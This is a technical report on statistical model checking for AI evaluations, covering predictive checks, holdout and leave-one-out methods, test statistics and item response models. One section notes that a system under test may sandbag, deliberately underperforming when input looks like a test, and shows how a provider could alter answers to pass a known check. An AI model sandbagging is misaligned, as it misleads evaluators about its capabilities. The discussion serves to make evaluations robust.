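# Model checking in AI evaluations: which methods detect misspecification, and which resist manipulation

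## What is being checked, and who could influence the result

In statistics, model checking means comparing a fitted model with data to find where the model fails. An analyst fits the model, works out what data it would generate if it were right, and looks for differences from the real data. (Computer scientists use the same phrase for proving that software meets a formal specification, which is a separate subject.) In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of items (questions or tasks), marks each answer, and then makes a claim that goes beyond the marks, such as an accuracy with an error bar, a place in a ranking, or a forecast about the next system. Evaluations need model checking because this last step relies on a statistical model, and if that model is wrong, the claim may be wrong even when every mark is right.

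### Two things called a model

AI researchers use "model" to mean a learned system such as GPT-4o, while statisticians use it to mean a set of assumptions, usually written as equations, about how data arise. An evaluation involves both. In this report, the *system under test* is the learned system whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, and the *evaluation model* is the statistical model that turns the system's item-by-item results into a score, an ability estimate or a forecast.

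The choice of statistical model can change an AI system's score even when its answers stay the same. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning. A plain average over all the answers is about 0.78, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The hierarchical model, which treats the two domains as draws from a common distribution, puts overall performance midway between the two rates. Both figures are valid, but the plain average describes performance on this particular set of questions, while the hierarchical estimate gives each domain equal weight. A reader who sees only "overall performance" cannot tell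 which the evaluator meant.

An evaluator who reports a simple count of right answers is still using an evaluation model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that, under some standard assumptions, the answers must follow the Rasch model if the count contains everything they can reveal about a system's ability, meaning that knowing which items the system got right adds nothing. In the Rasch model, items differ only in difficulty. Anyone who treats the count as a measure of ability has therefore assumed this model, knowingly or not.

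The evaluator also needs to define what counts as the system under test. An AI agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that calls the language model and may decide when to retry or skip a step. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) writes a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the language model, c the scaffold and j the scorer that grades the work. If the scaffold makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure, the score does not describe the language model, and a larger sample will not fix this. The evaluator can either let the language model make those decisions or report the score as a result for the whole system.

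### When a wrong evaluation model matters

A model gives data x the probability p(x | θ) when its parameters have the value θ, and the real process gives x the probability p*(x). Under the common definition, given in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024), the model is well specified if some value θ* makes p(x | θ*) equal to p*(x), and misspecified if no value does. More data cannot fix misspecification, because no parameter value matches the real process. Schmitt and colleagues also point out that estimates from a misspecified model can look perfectly legitimate.

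By this standard, nearly every evaluation model is misspecified. David Trafimow, co-editor of a psychology journal that banned p-values, argued in a 2020 debate that there is no point in collecting evidence against a model already known to be wrong. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that people can learn true things with a model that isn't true, and that a test's stated error probabilities need only be close to the actual ones. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends using checks to understand a model's limitations and then expand it. On either view, misspecification matters when repairing it would change the score, its error bar, a ranking or a forecast.

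Misspecification can make the standard error wrong without changing the score. In an invented example, an evaluator asks ten questions, each in two phrasings, and the system gets 16 of the 20 answers right. The evaluation model treats all 20 answers as independent, with the same success probability θ, so the score is 0.80 and its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. But if the system always gets both phrasings of a question right or both wrong, there are only ten independent results, and the standard error should be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. The score is still 0.80, but the standard error from the evaluation model is too small by nearly a third.

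Rankings can have a similar problem. *New Report* (2026), a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two language models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who computes error bars for benchmark accuracy but makes claims about generalized accuracy could publish a ranking that the data do not support.

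Generalized accuracy is the share of such questions that the system would get right, so it keeps its meaning even when the evaluation model is wrong. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) deals with targets of this sort. A latent ability, however, is a position on a scale that the evaluation model creates, so misspecification can cast doubt on what the number means as well as how large it is.

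### The ingredients of a check

*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) sets out a structure that most checks share. The model is a family of probability distributions indexed by θ. The reference distribution describes the datasets to expect if the model were right. A test statistic T reduces any dataset to a single number, and the analyst compares its value for the data being checked with the values that the reference distribution produces. The data being checked may be the data used to fit the evaluation model or data held out from that fit. Holding data out from the fit is different from holding them out from the *system's* training, and an item can be held out from one but not the other.

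In Bayesian statistics, the reference distribution comes from a prior or a posterior. The prior is a probability distribution over θ before the data come in, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data to give the posterior. For simplicity, let θ in the 20-answer example be either 0.5 or 0.8, each with prior probability one half. Sixteen right answers out of 20 are about 47 times as probable if θ is 0.8 as if it is 0.5, so the posterior probability of 0.8 is 0.98. The analyst draws a θ from the posterior, simulates 20 independent answers with it, and repeats both steps many times. The simulated datasets form the posterior predictive distribution. Drawing θ from the prior instead would give the prior predictive distribution.

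The predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic T is at least as large as in the real data. If T is the number of right answers, about 62% of the simulated datasets have 16 or more, so p = 0.62 and the model appears to fit. A result like this is almost guaranteed, because the analyst fitted θ to that number. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the guide to the widely used statistical programming language Stan, advises choosing a statistic that tests something other than the fit of a parameter. One such statistic is the number of questions on which both phrasings got the same mark, which is ten out of ten in the real data. With θ = 0.8 and independent answers, a pair agrees with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and all ten pairs agree with probability 0.68¹⁰, about 0.02. The small posterior weight on θ = 0.5 barely changes this, so p = 0.02. Rafi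 and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, suggest reading p-values as runs of heads from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.02 falls between five and six heads in a row, while the customary cutoff of 0.05 is only a little more surprising than four.

A p-value is *valid* if all its possible values are equally likely when the model is right, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases and below 0.5 in half of them. (Many papers call such a p-value "calibrated", which means something else for forecasts.) Validity depends on the reference distribution. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) drew two groups of 40 observations from the same heavily skewed distribution, so the true means were equal, and compared the group means with a t-test. Over many repetitions, the p-values were far from uniform, because the t-test assumes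 a reference distribution that suits bell-shaped data. With a simulated reference distribution, they were almost perfectly uniform. Posterior predictive p-values are generally not valid, because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it.

*Power* is the probability that a check rejects a wrong model, and it depends on how the model is wrong. Suppose θ is known to be 0.8 and a check rejects when p is below 0.05. The check on matching pairs then rejects only if all ten pairs agree, because nine or more agree in 12% of datasets even when the model is right. If the system always treats both phrasings alike, the power is 1. If the second answer repeats the first result only half the time and is otherwise a fresh attempt, each pair agrees with probability 0.84, and the power drops to 0.84¹⁰, or 17%, even though the answers are still dependent.

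A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the model, and many other models may fit them as well. A small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions without identifying the faulty one.

Data are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. The model above treats all 20 answers as exchangeable, although they come in pairs. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

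### The two-parameter logistic model

The 20-answer model gives every question the same chance of success, which no real benchmark would bear out. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, lets items differ. Its two-parameter logistic model (2PL) is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the ability of the system under test. The item's difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. Its discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b. A system one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.88 if a = 2. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so the analyst must fix the scale by convention, usually by giving abilities a standard normal distribution.

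Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks, with 192 language models as the test-takers and safe responses counted as correct. On all eight benchmarks, their tests rejected the Rasch model, which is the 2PL with the same discrimination *a* for every item. The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Given the proof about simple counts, the number of safe answers therefore does not fully summarize ability on these benchmarks; under the 2PL, answers to more discriminating items deserve more weight.

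The 2PL can also be wrong. It assumes that a single ability accounts for a system's performance on the whole benchmark, and that, given this ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. Two phrasings of the same question would violate the second assumption, as they did in the simpler model.

### Four parties with influence

So far, we have considered only accidental errors in the evaluation model. But four parties can affect whether a check passes, and some of them may want it to pass.

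The analyst chooses the test statistic, the prior, the cutoff and which results to publish. In the example, an analyst who preferred a pass could report the count of right answers, with its p-value of 0.62, and leave out the matching pairs. Greenland and colleagues include the absence of such selection among the assumptions behind any p-value, since a large p-value may have been selected for being large. Luettgau and colleagues concede that priors add to the analyst's freedom, but answer that other researchers can criticise an openly stated prior. That is a fair answer for the choices an analyst reports, but it doesn't address checks that the analyst ran and left out.

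Developers can influence the result before the evaluation begins. They can train a system on the test items, by accident or on purpose, or build several versions and release the one that does best on the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) counts contamination of the training data with test items among the sources of score variation unrelated to the capability being measured. The evaluation model may fit contaminated results very well, because a system that has memorised the answers can look just like one of high ability.

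The provider runs the service that the evaluator uses to reach the system, so it controls which answers come back. Developer and provider are often the same company, but many firms host systems that others built. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider a service that advertises one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a system) but runs another. The evaluation model might then be sound, and the results might accurately describe a system other than the one advertised.

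Finally, the system under test may behave differently when the input looks like a test, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). This can happen even if nobody at the developer or the provider intended it.

Power measures how well a check detects honest error, meaning error that arises without regard to the check. Resistance to manipulation is a separate property, because a party who knows the check can tailor the answers to pass it. Suppose the provider in the example knows that the analyst will count matching pairs, a check with a power of 1 against the original error. The provider changes one wrong answer out of the 20 into a right one. Nine pairs now agree instead of ten, the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and the evaluation model passes with an error bar about as misleading as before. A check can also resist manipulation but lack power. An auditor who picks a statistic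 at random after the answers are in gives the provider little to target, but may well pick one with no power against the error that is there. Recommending a method therefore requires separate evidence of its power and its resistance to manipulation.

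## Posterior predictive checks, and the same check on held-out data

The posterior predictive check is probably the most widely used check of Bayesian models, according to Li and Huggins, because it needs only the fitted model and a way to simulate from it. It has four steps:

1. Fit the evaluation model to the data y, which gives a posterior distribution for its parameters θ.
2. Draw one value of θ from the posterior and use it to simulate a dataset y_rep of the same size as y.
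3. Compute the test statistic T for both datasets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often T(y_rep) is at least as large as T(y).

The share of repetitions in which this happens estimates the predictive p-value,

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ), where y_rep has the distribution p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

The integral averages the model's predictions over every value of θ, weighted by its posterior probability.

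*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the method to George Box, who in 1980 compared the data with the *prior* predictive distribution. Box's check tests the prior along with the rest of the model, and it has little power when the prior is vague. If an evaluator considers all success rates between 0 and 1 equally likely, every score from 0 to 20 on a 20-item test is equally likely, so no score can be surprising. In 1984 Donald Rubin replaced the prior in Box's framework with the posterior, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the method in 1996 to statistics T(y, θ) that depend on the parameters as well as the data. An example is the squared distance of each observation from its expected value under θ, divided by its variance under θ and averaged over the dataset. The analyst computes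 T for the real and the simulated data using the same draw of θ.

### Using the same data twice

A simple case shows how much it can matter that the check fits and judges the model on the same data. Suppose an analyst models n observations as normal with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, and starts from a flat prior, which favours no value of μ. If the observations average ȳ, the posterior for μ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. The average of a simulated dataset varies around the μ that produced it, again with variance σ²/n. Adding the two sources of variation gives

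ȳ_rep ~ N(ȳ, 2σ²/n).

If the test statistic is the average, the p-value is the probability that ȳ_rep is at least ȳ. Since ȳ_rep has a symmetric distribution around ȳ, this probability is 0.5 whatever the data.

Moran and colleagues work through the same case with a normal prior, where the p-value converges to 0.5 as n grows. They then suppose that the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The p-value still converges to 0.5, even though the normal model is badly wrong.

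A fresh sample removes the problem. If the analyst collects n new observations with average ȳ_new, and compares the simulations with those, the p-value becomes

p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ_new − ȳ) / (σ√(2/n)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the model is right, ȳ_new and ȳ are independent averages, each with variance σ²/n, so their difference has variance 2σ²/n. The fraction inside Φ is then a standard normal variable and p is uniform, which is what validity requires.

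The average is an extreme choice because it is the quantity the analyst fitted. James Robins and colleagues showed in 2000 that, in large samples, the p-value always goes to 0.5 if the statistic is perfectly correlated with the parameter estimates, and is uniformly distributed if the statistic is independent of them. Most statistics fall between these two cases, and Moran and colleagues point out that analysts often can't tell where.

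Gelman replies to this criticism that a posterior predictive p-value need not be uniform to be useful. It is the probability that another dataset generated by the fitted model would have a value of T at least as large as the observed one. By that definition, 0.5 is the right answer in the example, because a model with a free mean will reproduce the sample average, and an analyst who cares only about the average has nothing to repair. Small p-values also keep some of their usual meaning. *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* (2026), a study of model checking in astrophysics, cites Meng's result that when the model is right, p falls below any cutoff α with probability at most 2α. At a cutoff of 0.05, this allows false alarms in up to 10% of datasets, though they are usually much rarer because the p-values bunch around 0.5.

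The reply works for an analyst who treats a small p-value as an alarm, but less well for a reader who is told that an evaluation model passed. A valid p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable, but if p-values for this model and statistic nearly always fall between 0.49 and 0.51, then 0.4 is a warning. The reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing the distribution of the p-value, which evaluators would have to estimate by further simulation and publish.

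### Checking on data held out from the fit

Collecting a second dataset is often impossible, so the holdout predictive check splits the existing one. The analyst fits the evaluation model to one part, y_obs, simulates datasets the size of the other part, y_new, and reports

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new ).

Li and Huggins independently developed the same procedure, which they call the single split predictive check. Both papers prove that its p-value is valid in large samples if T is approximately normal, as averages usually are, and the model meets standard regularity conditions. In the Cauchy example, the probability that the holdout check on the average rejects the normal model tends to 1.

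Moran and colleagues also tested the method on overfitting. They simulated n = 50 observations from a linear regression with p = 100 coefficients, five set to 3.5 and the other 95 drawn from a standard normal distribution. They fitted a ridge regression, in which a prior with variance c pulls every coefficient towards zero. When c is small, the pull is strong and the estimates stay close to the true coefficients, but when c is large, the model fits the noise in the 50 observations and the estimates are poor. The test statistic was the average squared residual, with each residual divided by its standard deviation under the model.

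Over 100 repetitions, the posterior predictive p-value stayed close to 0.5 for every value of c. A model that has fitted the noise in y simulates data scattered around the same overfitted line, so the simulated residuals look like the real ones. The holdout p-values were roughly uniform for small c and concentrated near 0 for large c, because the overfitted line missed the new observations by far more than the model predicted. Box's prior predictive check also rejected the worst models, but only at larger values of c. In a topic model (a model of which words occur together) fitted to *New York Times* articles, the holdout check also detected overfitting that the posterior check missed.

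The ridge model in this experiment was correctly specified, since the data came from a linear regression with normal noise. It predicted badly because it combined a loose prior with too few observations. A holdout check can therefore reject a well-specified evaluation model whose predictions are bad, which is useful to an evaluator who intends to use those predictions. Such a rejection could easily happen with the 2PL, which has two parameters for every item and may have only a few dozen systems to estimate them from.

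Two methods keep all the data and adjust the posterior predictive p-value to make it closer to uniform. Robins and colleagues proposed simulating datasets from the fitted model, running the posterior check on each, and reporting where the real p-value falls among the simulated ones. Nils Hjort and colleagues proposed the same in 2006, but with datasets simulated from the prior. Neither method detected the overfitting in the ridge experiment at any value of c.

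The normal example shows why. The original p-value is 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy, apart from a little random error from the finite number of simulations, so no transformation of it can distinguish the two cases. Recalibration ranks this random error and spreads it over the interval from 0 to 1. The recalibrated p-value is therefore uniform whether the model is right or wrong, and a test at the 5% level rejects 5% of the time in both cases.

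Holding data out leaves fewer observations for the fit, limits the analyst to statistics that can be computed on part of the data, and makes the p-value depend on how the data are split. An analyst who wants the check to pass can try several splits and report a convenient one, unless someone fixed the split beforehand. A random split also doesn't reveal training on the benchmark, because memorised items land in both parts and the fit to one part predicts the other well.

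### The limit on the power of one split

A check with a valid p-value can still have low power, even with unlimited data. According to Li and Huggins, the power of the holdout check tends to 1 as the data grow if the best-fitting version of the model gives the wrong expected value for T, but may level off far below 1 if that value is right.

The normal model again shows the reason. Let the analyst assume a standard deviation of σ when the true one is σ₀, and write ρ = σ₀/σ. The model can still match the mean of the data, so its expected value for the average is correct. The difference ȳ_new − ȳ really has a standard deviation of σ₀√(2/n), while the check divides it by σ√(2/n). The sample size cancels, and what remains is ρ times a standard normal variable. A two-sided check at the 5% level rejects when this exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which happens with probability

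2Φ(−1.96/ρ).

(The paper defines z as the upper normal quantile, but the formula holds only with the lower, negative one.) At ρ = 2, when the true spread is twice what the model assumes, the power is about 33%. At ρ = 0.5, the check rejects fewer than one dataset in 10,000, far below the 5% false alarm rate. More data do not help in either case. The limit does not apply to the Cauchy example because a Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, which makes ρ infinite.

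This matters for evaluations because a correct score with a wrong standard error is this kind of error. In the earlier example, a system treats both phrasings of a question alike. If there are many such questions and the split keeps each question's two phrasings together, the true variance of each half's score is double what the independence model implies, so ρ = √2. A holdout check on the score then rejects about 17% of the time, and adding more questions doesn't change that rate. If the analyst instead puts all the first phrasings in one half and all the second phrasings in the other, the two halves have identical scores and the check never rejects.

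How the analyst splits grouped data therefore determines what the check can detect. Li and Huggins advise splitting within groups to test the model of individual observations, and holding out whole groups to test the model of how groups differ. With time-ordered data, an analyst who wants to forecast should fit the earlier part and hold out the later part, while one who wants to describe a fixed dataset can hold out observations from across the whole series. Li and Huggins recommend equal halves by default, because in small samples a very uneven split leaves too little data either to fit the model or to compute the statistic.

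### Many small splits

A wrong value of ρ changes the distribution of the p-values, even where a single p-value is uninformative. For the normal model, the table gives the limiting power of a two-sided check at the 5% level and the share of p-values between 0.25 and 0.75.

| True spread over assumed spread (ρ) | Limiting power of one split | p-values between 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 82% |
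| 1 (model right) | 5% | 50% |
| √2 | 17% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% |
| 14.2 | 89% | 4% |

Li and Huggins use this in their divided check. The analyst splits the data into k non-overlapping folds and runs a holdout check within each, fitting on one part of the fold and testing on the other, which gives k p-values. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these p-values with the uniform distribution by measuring the largest gap between the two. If the evaluation model is wrong in a way that changes the distribution of the p-values, the power of the divided check tends to 1 as the number of folds grows, even at ρ = 0.5, where the p-values bunch in the middle.

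The number of folds has to grow more slowly than the number of observations, because each fold must be large enough for its p-value to be nearly valid. For N observations, Li and Huggins suggest about N^0.49 folds if the model is well-behaved and N^0.39 if it is less regular. In their simulations, exponents above one half produced too many false alarms. Splitting each fold 10/90 or 90/10 also produced too many, even with 5,000 observations.

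One of these simulations fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance of a count equals its mean, to counts whose variance was 201 times their mean, an extreme case of *overdispersion* (last row of the table). With the average count as the statistic, the posterior predictive check had almost no power at any sample size, while the power of the single split levelled off near 90% and that of the divided check approached 100%. With the average *squared* count, which responds directly to the variance, all three approached 100%, so a better statistic can make a more elaborate check unnecessary.

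The divided check may have too few folds on benchmarks of ordinary size. At ρ = 0.5 or ρ = 2, the largest gap between the distribution of the p-values and the uniform distribution is about 0.16. With k folds, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level when the observed gap exceeds roughly 1.36/√k, a threshold that falls to 0.16 at about 70 folds. Under the N^0.49 rule, 70 folds require about 6,000 observations, and a benchmark of 1,000 items gives only 29. Li and Huggins accordingly recommend the single split for small datasets and gross errors, and the divided check for large datasets and subtle errors.

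With enough data, the divided check will also reject models whose errors are too small to matter. Li and Huggins observe that the single split's insensitivity to small deviations may be an advantage, since such deviations are almost inevitable.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Splitting in half wastes data that the fit could use. Leave-one-out checks hold out a single observation, fit the model to the remaining n − 1, and record where the missing observation falls in its predictive distribution:

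uᵢ = P( ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ ).

Here ỹᵢ is the model's prediction for observation i, and uᵢ is called the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. A value of 0.97 means the observation is larger than 97% of the model's predictions for it. The analyst computes uᵢ for every observation and tests whether the n values are uniformly distributed. Software usually avoids fitting the model n times by reweighting draws from a single posterior.

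The n leave-one-out values are not independent, because each observation is held out from its own prediction but contributes to all the others. In a normal model with two observations and a flat prior, each prediction is centred on the other observation, so one observation lies as far above its prediction as the other lies below its own. If one value is u, the other is 1 − u. In larger samples the dependence is weaker, but the values still balance each other and spread more evenly between 0 and 1 than independent uniform values would. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that the dependence fades as the number of observations grows relative to the effective number of parameters.

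Standard uniformity tests assume independence, so the extra evenness counts as good fit. Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect with data from 50 groups, using a flexible model that fitted them well. They simulated 5,000 datasets per setting. A test at the 5% level should have rejected the model in about 5% of them, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it in between 0% and 0.2%. The test will therefore also be less likely to detect a bad model.

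Their remedy is to compute a separate p-value for each uᵢ and combine these with a rule that tolerates dependence. The rule converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results, and compares the average with a Cauchy distribution. A p-value near zero becomes a very large number, so a few very small p-values dominate the average, and dependence among the rest has little effect on the tail of the distribution. One version, PIET-C, rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of datasets in the same experiment. It also had much higher power than the competing methods when the data had heavier tails than the model.

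The power of the new tests dropped to zero when the data had *lighter* tails than the model. PIET-C's p-value for a single observation is twice the smaller of uᵢ and 1 − uᵢ, so it is small only for extreme observations. When a model overstates the variation in the data, there are fewer extreme observations than the model predicts. The single split misses the same kind of error at ρ = 0.5. In an evaluation, this error would make the error bars too wide, which can hide a real difference between two systems.

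Leave-one-out checks also need suitable data, because they can miss overdispersion in right-or-wrong answers. For these answers, the usual practice is to pick uᵢ at random from the range that corresponds to the observed mark. If the model's success rate is correct, these values are uniform even when the answers depend on each other. An evaluator looking for overdispersion should therefore apply the check to counts, such as the number of successes in ten runs of the same item. Tesso and Vehtari applied the check to simulated counts that varied more than a binomial model allows, and their tests generally matched or beat the alternatives.

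Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, avoid holding out data. They object that splitting loses information and usually requires several fits, and that predictive checks in general require the analyst to choose statistics. Their method relies on the fact that if θ is drawn from the prior and the data from the model, a single draw from the posterior is distributed like the prior. They express every random quantity in the model as a number that should be uniformly distributed, then test whether a posterior draw of these numbers is uniform. Combining many draws requires the same Cauchy rule, and in the 50-group experiment of Tesso and Vehtari the combined test rejected 6% to 11% of datasets instead of 5%.

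### A study in which split checks did worst

The evidence so far favours holding data out, but *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* found that split checks, which hold data out, were consistently the least informative of the several predictive checks it compared. The study simulated catalogues of 70 black-hole mergers, about as many as detectors had found by the end of their third observing run. It tested whether each check could expose a deliberately wrong model of how black holes' spins tilt relative to their orbits. The cosine of the tilt runs from −1 to 1, and the true values clustered at both ends of this range, but the model had a single bell-shaped peak. The paper advises against using split checks on catalogues of the present size.

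The first of their two reasons is that splitting halved the catalogues to 35 events each, so the statistics varied more and real discrepancies were harder to distinguish from noise.

The other reason is that the tilts being checked came partly from the model itself. Tilts can't be observed directly, so the standard practice in the field is to draw a plausible tilt for each event by combining the noisy signal with the fitted population model, then compare those draws with the model's predictions. When the signal contains little information, the draws mostly reflect the population model, and the check compares the model with itself. The paper's alternative was to compare the tilts that best explain each signal on its own, without using the population model. With fairly noisy measurements, and with the share of events whose tilt has a cosine beyond ±0.5 as the statistic, the standard check gave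 a p-value of 0.144 and the alternative gave one below 0.001. With realistic noise from the third observing run, both checks missed the misfit, although about 85% of the true tilts had cosines beyond ±0.5 and the fitted model predicted about 50%.

All the split checks in the study used the standard draws. Holding out half of the events did not help, because the checks still combined each held-out signal with the population model before computing the statistic. In the ridge experiment, by contrast, the held-out observations were raw numbers, unaffected by the fitted model. The study does not show how a split check would perform on the best-explaining tilts or with larger catalogues.

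The models also failed in different ways. The ridge regression had more coefficients than observations and fitted their noise, an error that shows up only in data not used for the fit. The model of tilts had two parameters, a centre and a width, so it could hardly overfit 70 events. Its distribution had the wrong shape, which a check on the full catalogue could detect with any statistic that the centre and width did not already determine. Splitting the catalogue reduced a risk of overfitting that was already small, and left only half of the events for the check. Sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the ridge experiment used only 50 observations.

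For an AI evaluation, this suggests holding data out when the evaluation model has many parameters relative to the data, or when the statistic is close to something the analyst fitted. With a simple model and a small benchmark, a posterior predictive check on the full data may detect more. In both cases the statistic should be computed from the marks themselves, not from abilities drawn from the posterior. On a short benchmark, the answers give little information about each system's ability, so the draws mostly reflect the 2PL's usual assumption that abilities are normally distributed. An evaluator can't check that assumption by looking at the shape of the draws, because they will look normal whatever the true abilities are.

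## How the choice of test statistic decides what a check can see

Suppose a system attempts 50 tasks eight times each and passes 240 of the 400 attempts, a score of 60%. The evaluation model treats the attempts as independent and gives them all the same success probability θ. The system actually passes 25 of the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other 25 with probability 0.3. These probabilities average 0.6, so the model fits the overall score.

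A posterior predictive check on the score finds nothing wrong, because the analyst fitted θ to the score. Holding out data helps only a little. By the formula in the previous section, a holdout check on the score rejects the model about 30% of the time if the analyst holds out half of the tasks. The check rejects the model about 1% of the time if the analyst instead holds out half of the attempts on every task, because both parts then contain the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

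The variance of the number of passes per task does reveal the misfit. Under the model it should be 8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.92, but it is actually about 7. Chance alone produces a variance of 0.72 on an easy task and 1.68 on a hard one, or 1.2 on average. The difference between easy and hard tasks adds 2.4² = 5.76, because the system averages 7.2 passes on easy tasks and 2.4 on hard ones, each 2.4 away from the overall mean of 4.8. Datasets simulated from the model have an average variance of 1.92, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the real value is nearly 14 standard deviations too high and the p-value is practically zero.

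Whether this failure matters depends on the claim. The model gives the score a standard error of √(0.24/400), or 2.4 points. If the claim is about new tasks of this kind, the correct standard error is √(6.96/64/50), or 4.7 points, and the model's 95% intervals would contain the true success rate only about 70% of the time. If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, the correct standard error is 1.9 points, and the model's error bar is slightly too wide. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) proves that the coverage of a related Bayesian method's intervals can come arbitrarily close to zero when the predictive model misses relevant features of the data.

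A statistic usually has little power if the model fits it directly, and more if it captures a feature the model doesn't fit. Repairing the model therefore changes which statistics are useful. Suppose the analyst lets the success probability vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. This model has one parameter for the average and one for the spread, so it can match the variance as well as the score. The table gives the values to expect for several statistics.

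| Statistic | Single probability | Beta distribution | Truth (two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total passes | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Variance of passes per task | 1.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Tasks passed all eight times | 0.8 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Tasks passed four or five times | 25.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Tasks never passed | 0.03 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The beta model is still wrong, because the tasks form two groups and the model spreads them out. The strongest evidence of this in the table is the number of tasks passed four or five times, but the gap between 10 and 5.5 is only about 1.6 standard deviations, which a check on 50 tasks could easily miss. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants an error bar, since the beta model also gives 4.7 points, but it would matter to one who wants to know how many tasks the system cannot solve. A sensible test statistic therefore measures the feature of the data that would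 change the evaluator's claim.

### Statistics that depend on the parameters

The variance depends only on the data. Statisticians call a statistic T(y, θ) that also depends on the parameters, like those of Gelman, Meng and Stern, a *realized discrepancy*. For the 50 tasks, with yᵢ passes on task i, one such measure is

T(y, θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − 8θ)² / (8θ(1 − θ)).

The analyst again uses the same draw of θ to compute T for the real and the simulated data. At θ = 0.6, T is about 50 for the simulated data, or one per task, and about 181 for the real data. The gap is similar for every plausible θ, so this check also rejects the single-probability model.

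An analyst can instead remove the parameters by averaging T over the posterior, but this normally means refitting the model to every simulated dataset. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2022) avoids the refitting by averaging T over a posterior fitted to a separate part of the data, so one fit can be used for every dataset. When combined with a holdout check, this method splits the data into three parts: one to fit the model, one to check it and one to define the statistic.

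### Rejection rates in item response models

Several questions about the same passage could violate the 2PL's assumption that answers are independent given ability. For a pair of items, let n₁₁ be the number of test-takers who pass both, n₀₀ the number who fail both, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers who pass only one. The *odds ratio* is n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁). It exceeds 1 even under a correct 2PL, because able test-takers tend to pass both items, so the check flags odds ratios more extreme than those the fitted model produces. The covariance, (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁)/N² for N test-takers, uses the same four counts. The χ² statistic sums the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

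Kuhfeld's *A Posterior Predictive Model Checking Method Assuming Posterior Normality* (2016) compared these statistics on simulated tests of 20 items in four clusters of five. Each cluster drew on an extra ability that the fitted 2PL left out. In the strong version, items discriminated 1.5 times as sharply on the extra ability as on the main one, and in the mild version half as sharply. The checks flagged a pair of items if its p-value was below 0.05 or above 0.95, so a valid p-value would give 10% false alarms. The table shows how often they flagged pairs from the same cluster and pairs simulated without dependence.

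| Statistic | No dependence, N = 250 | Strong, N = 250 | No dependence, N = 1,000 | Mild, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0% | 47% | 0% | 2% |
| Log odds ratio | 4% | 87% | 4% | 13% |
| Covariance | 8% | 94% | 10% | 30% |

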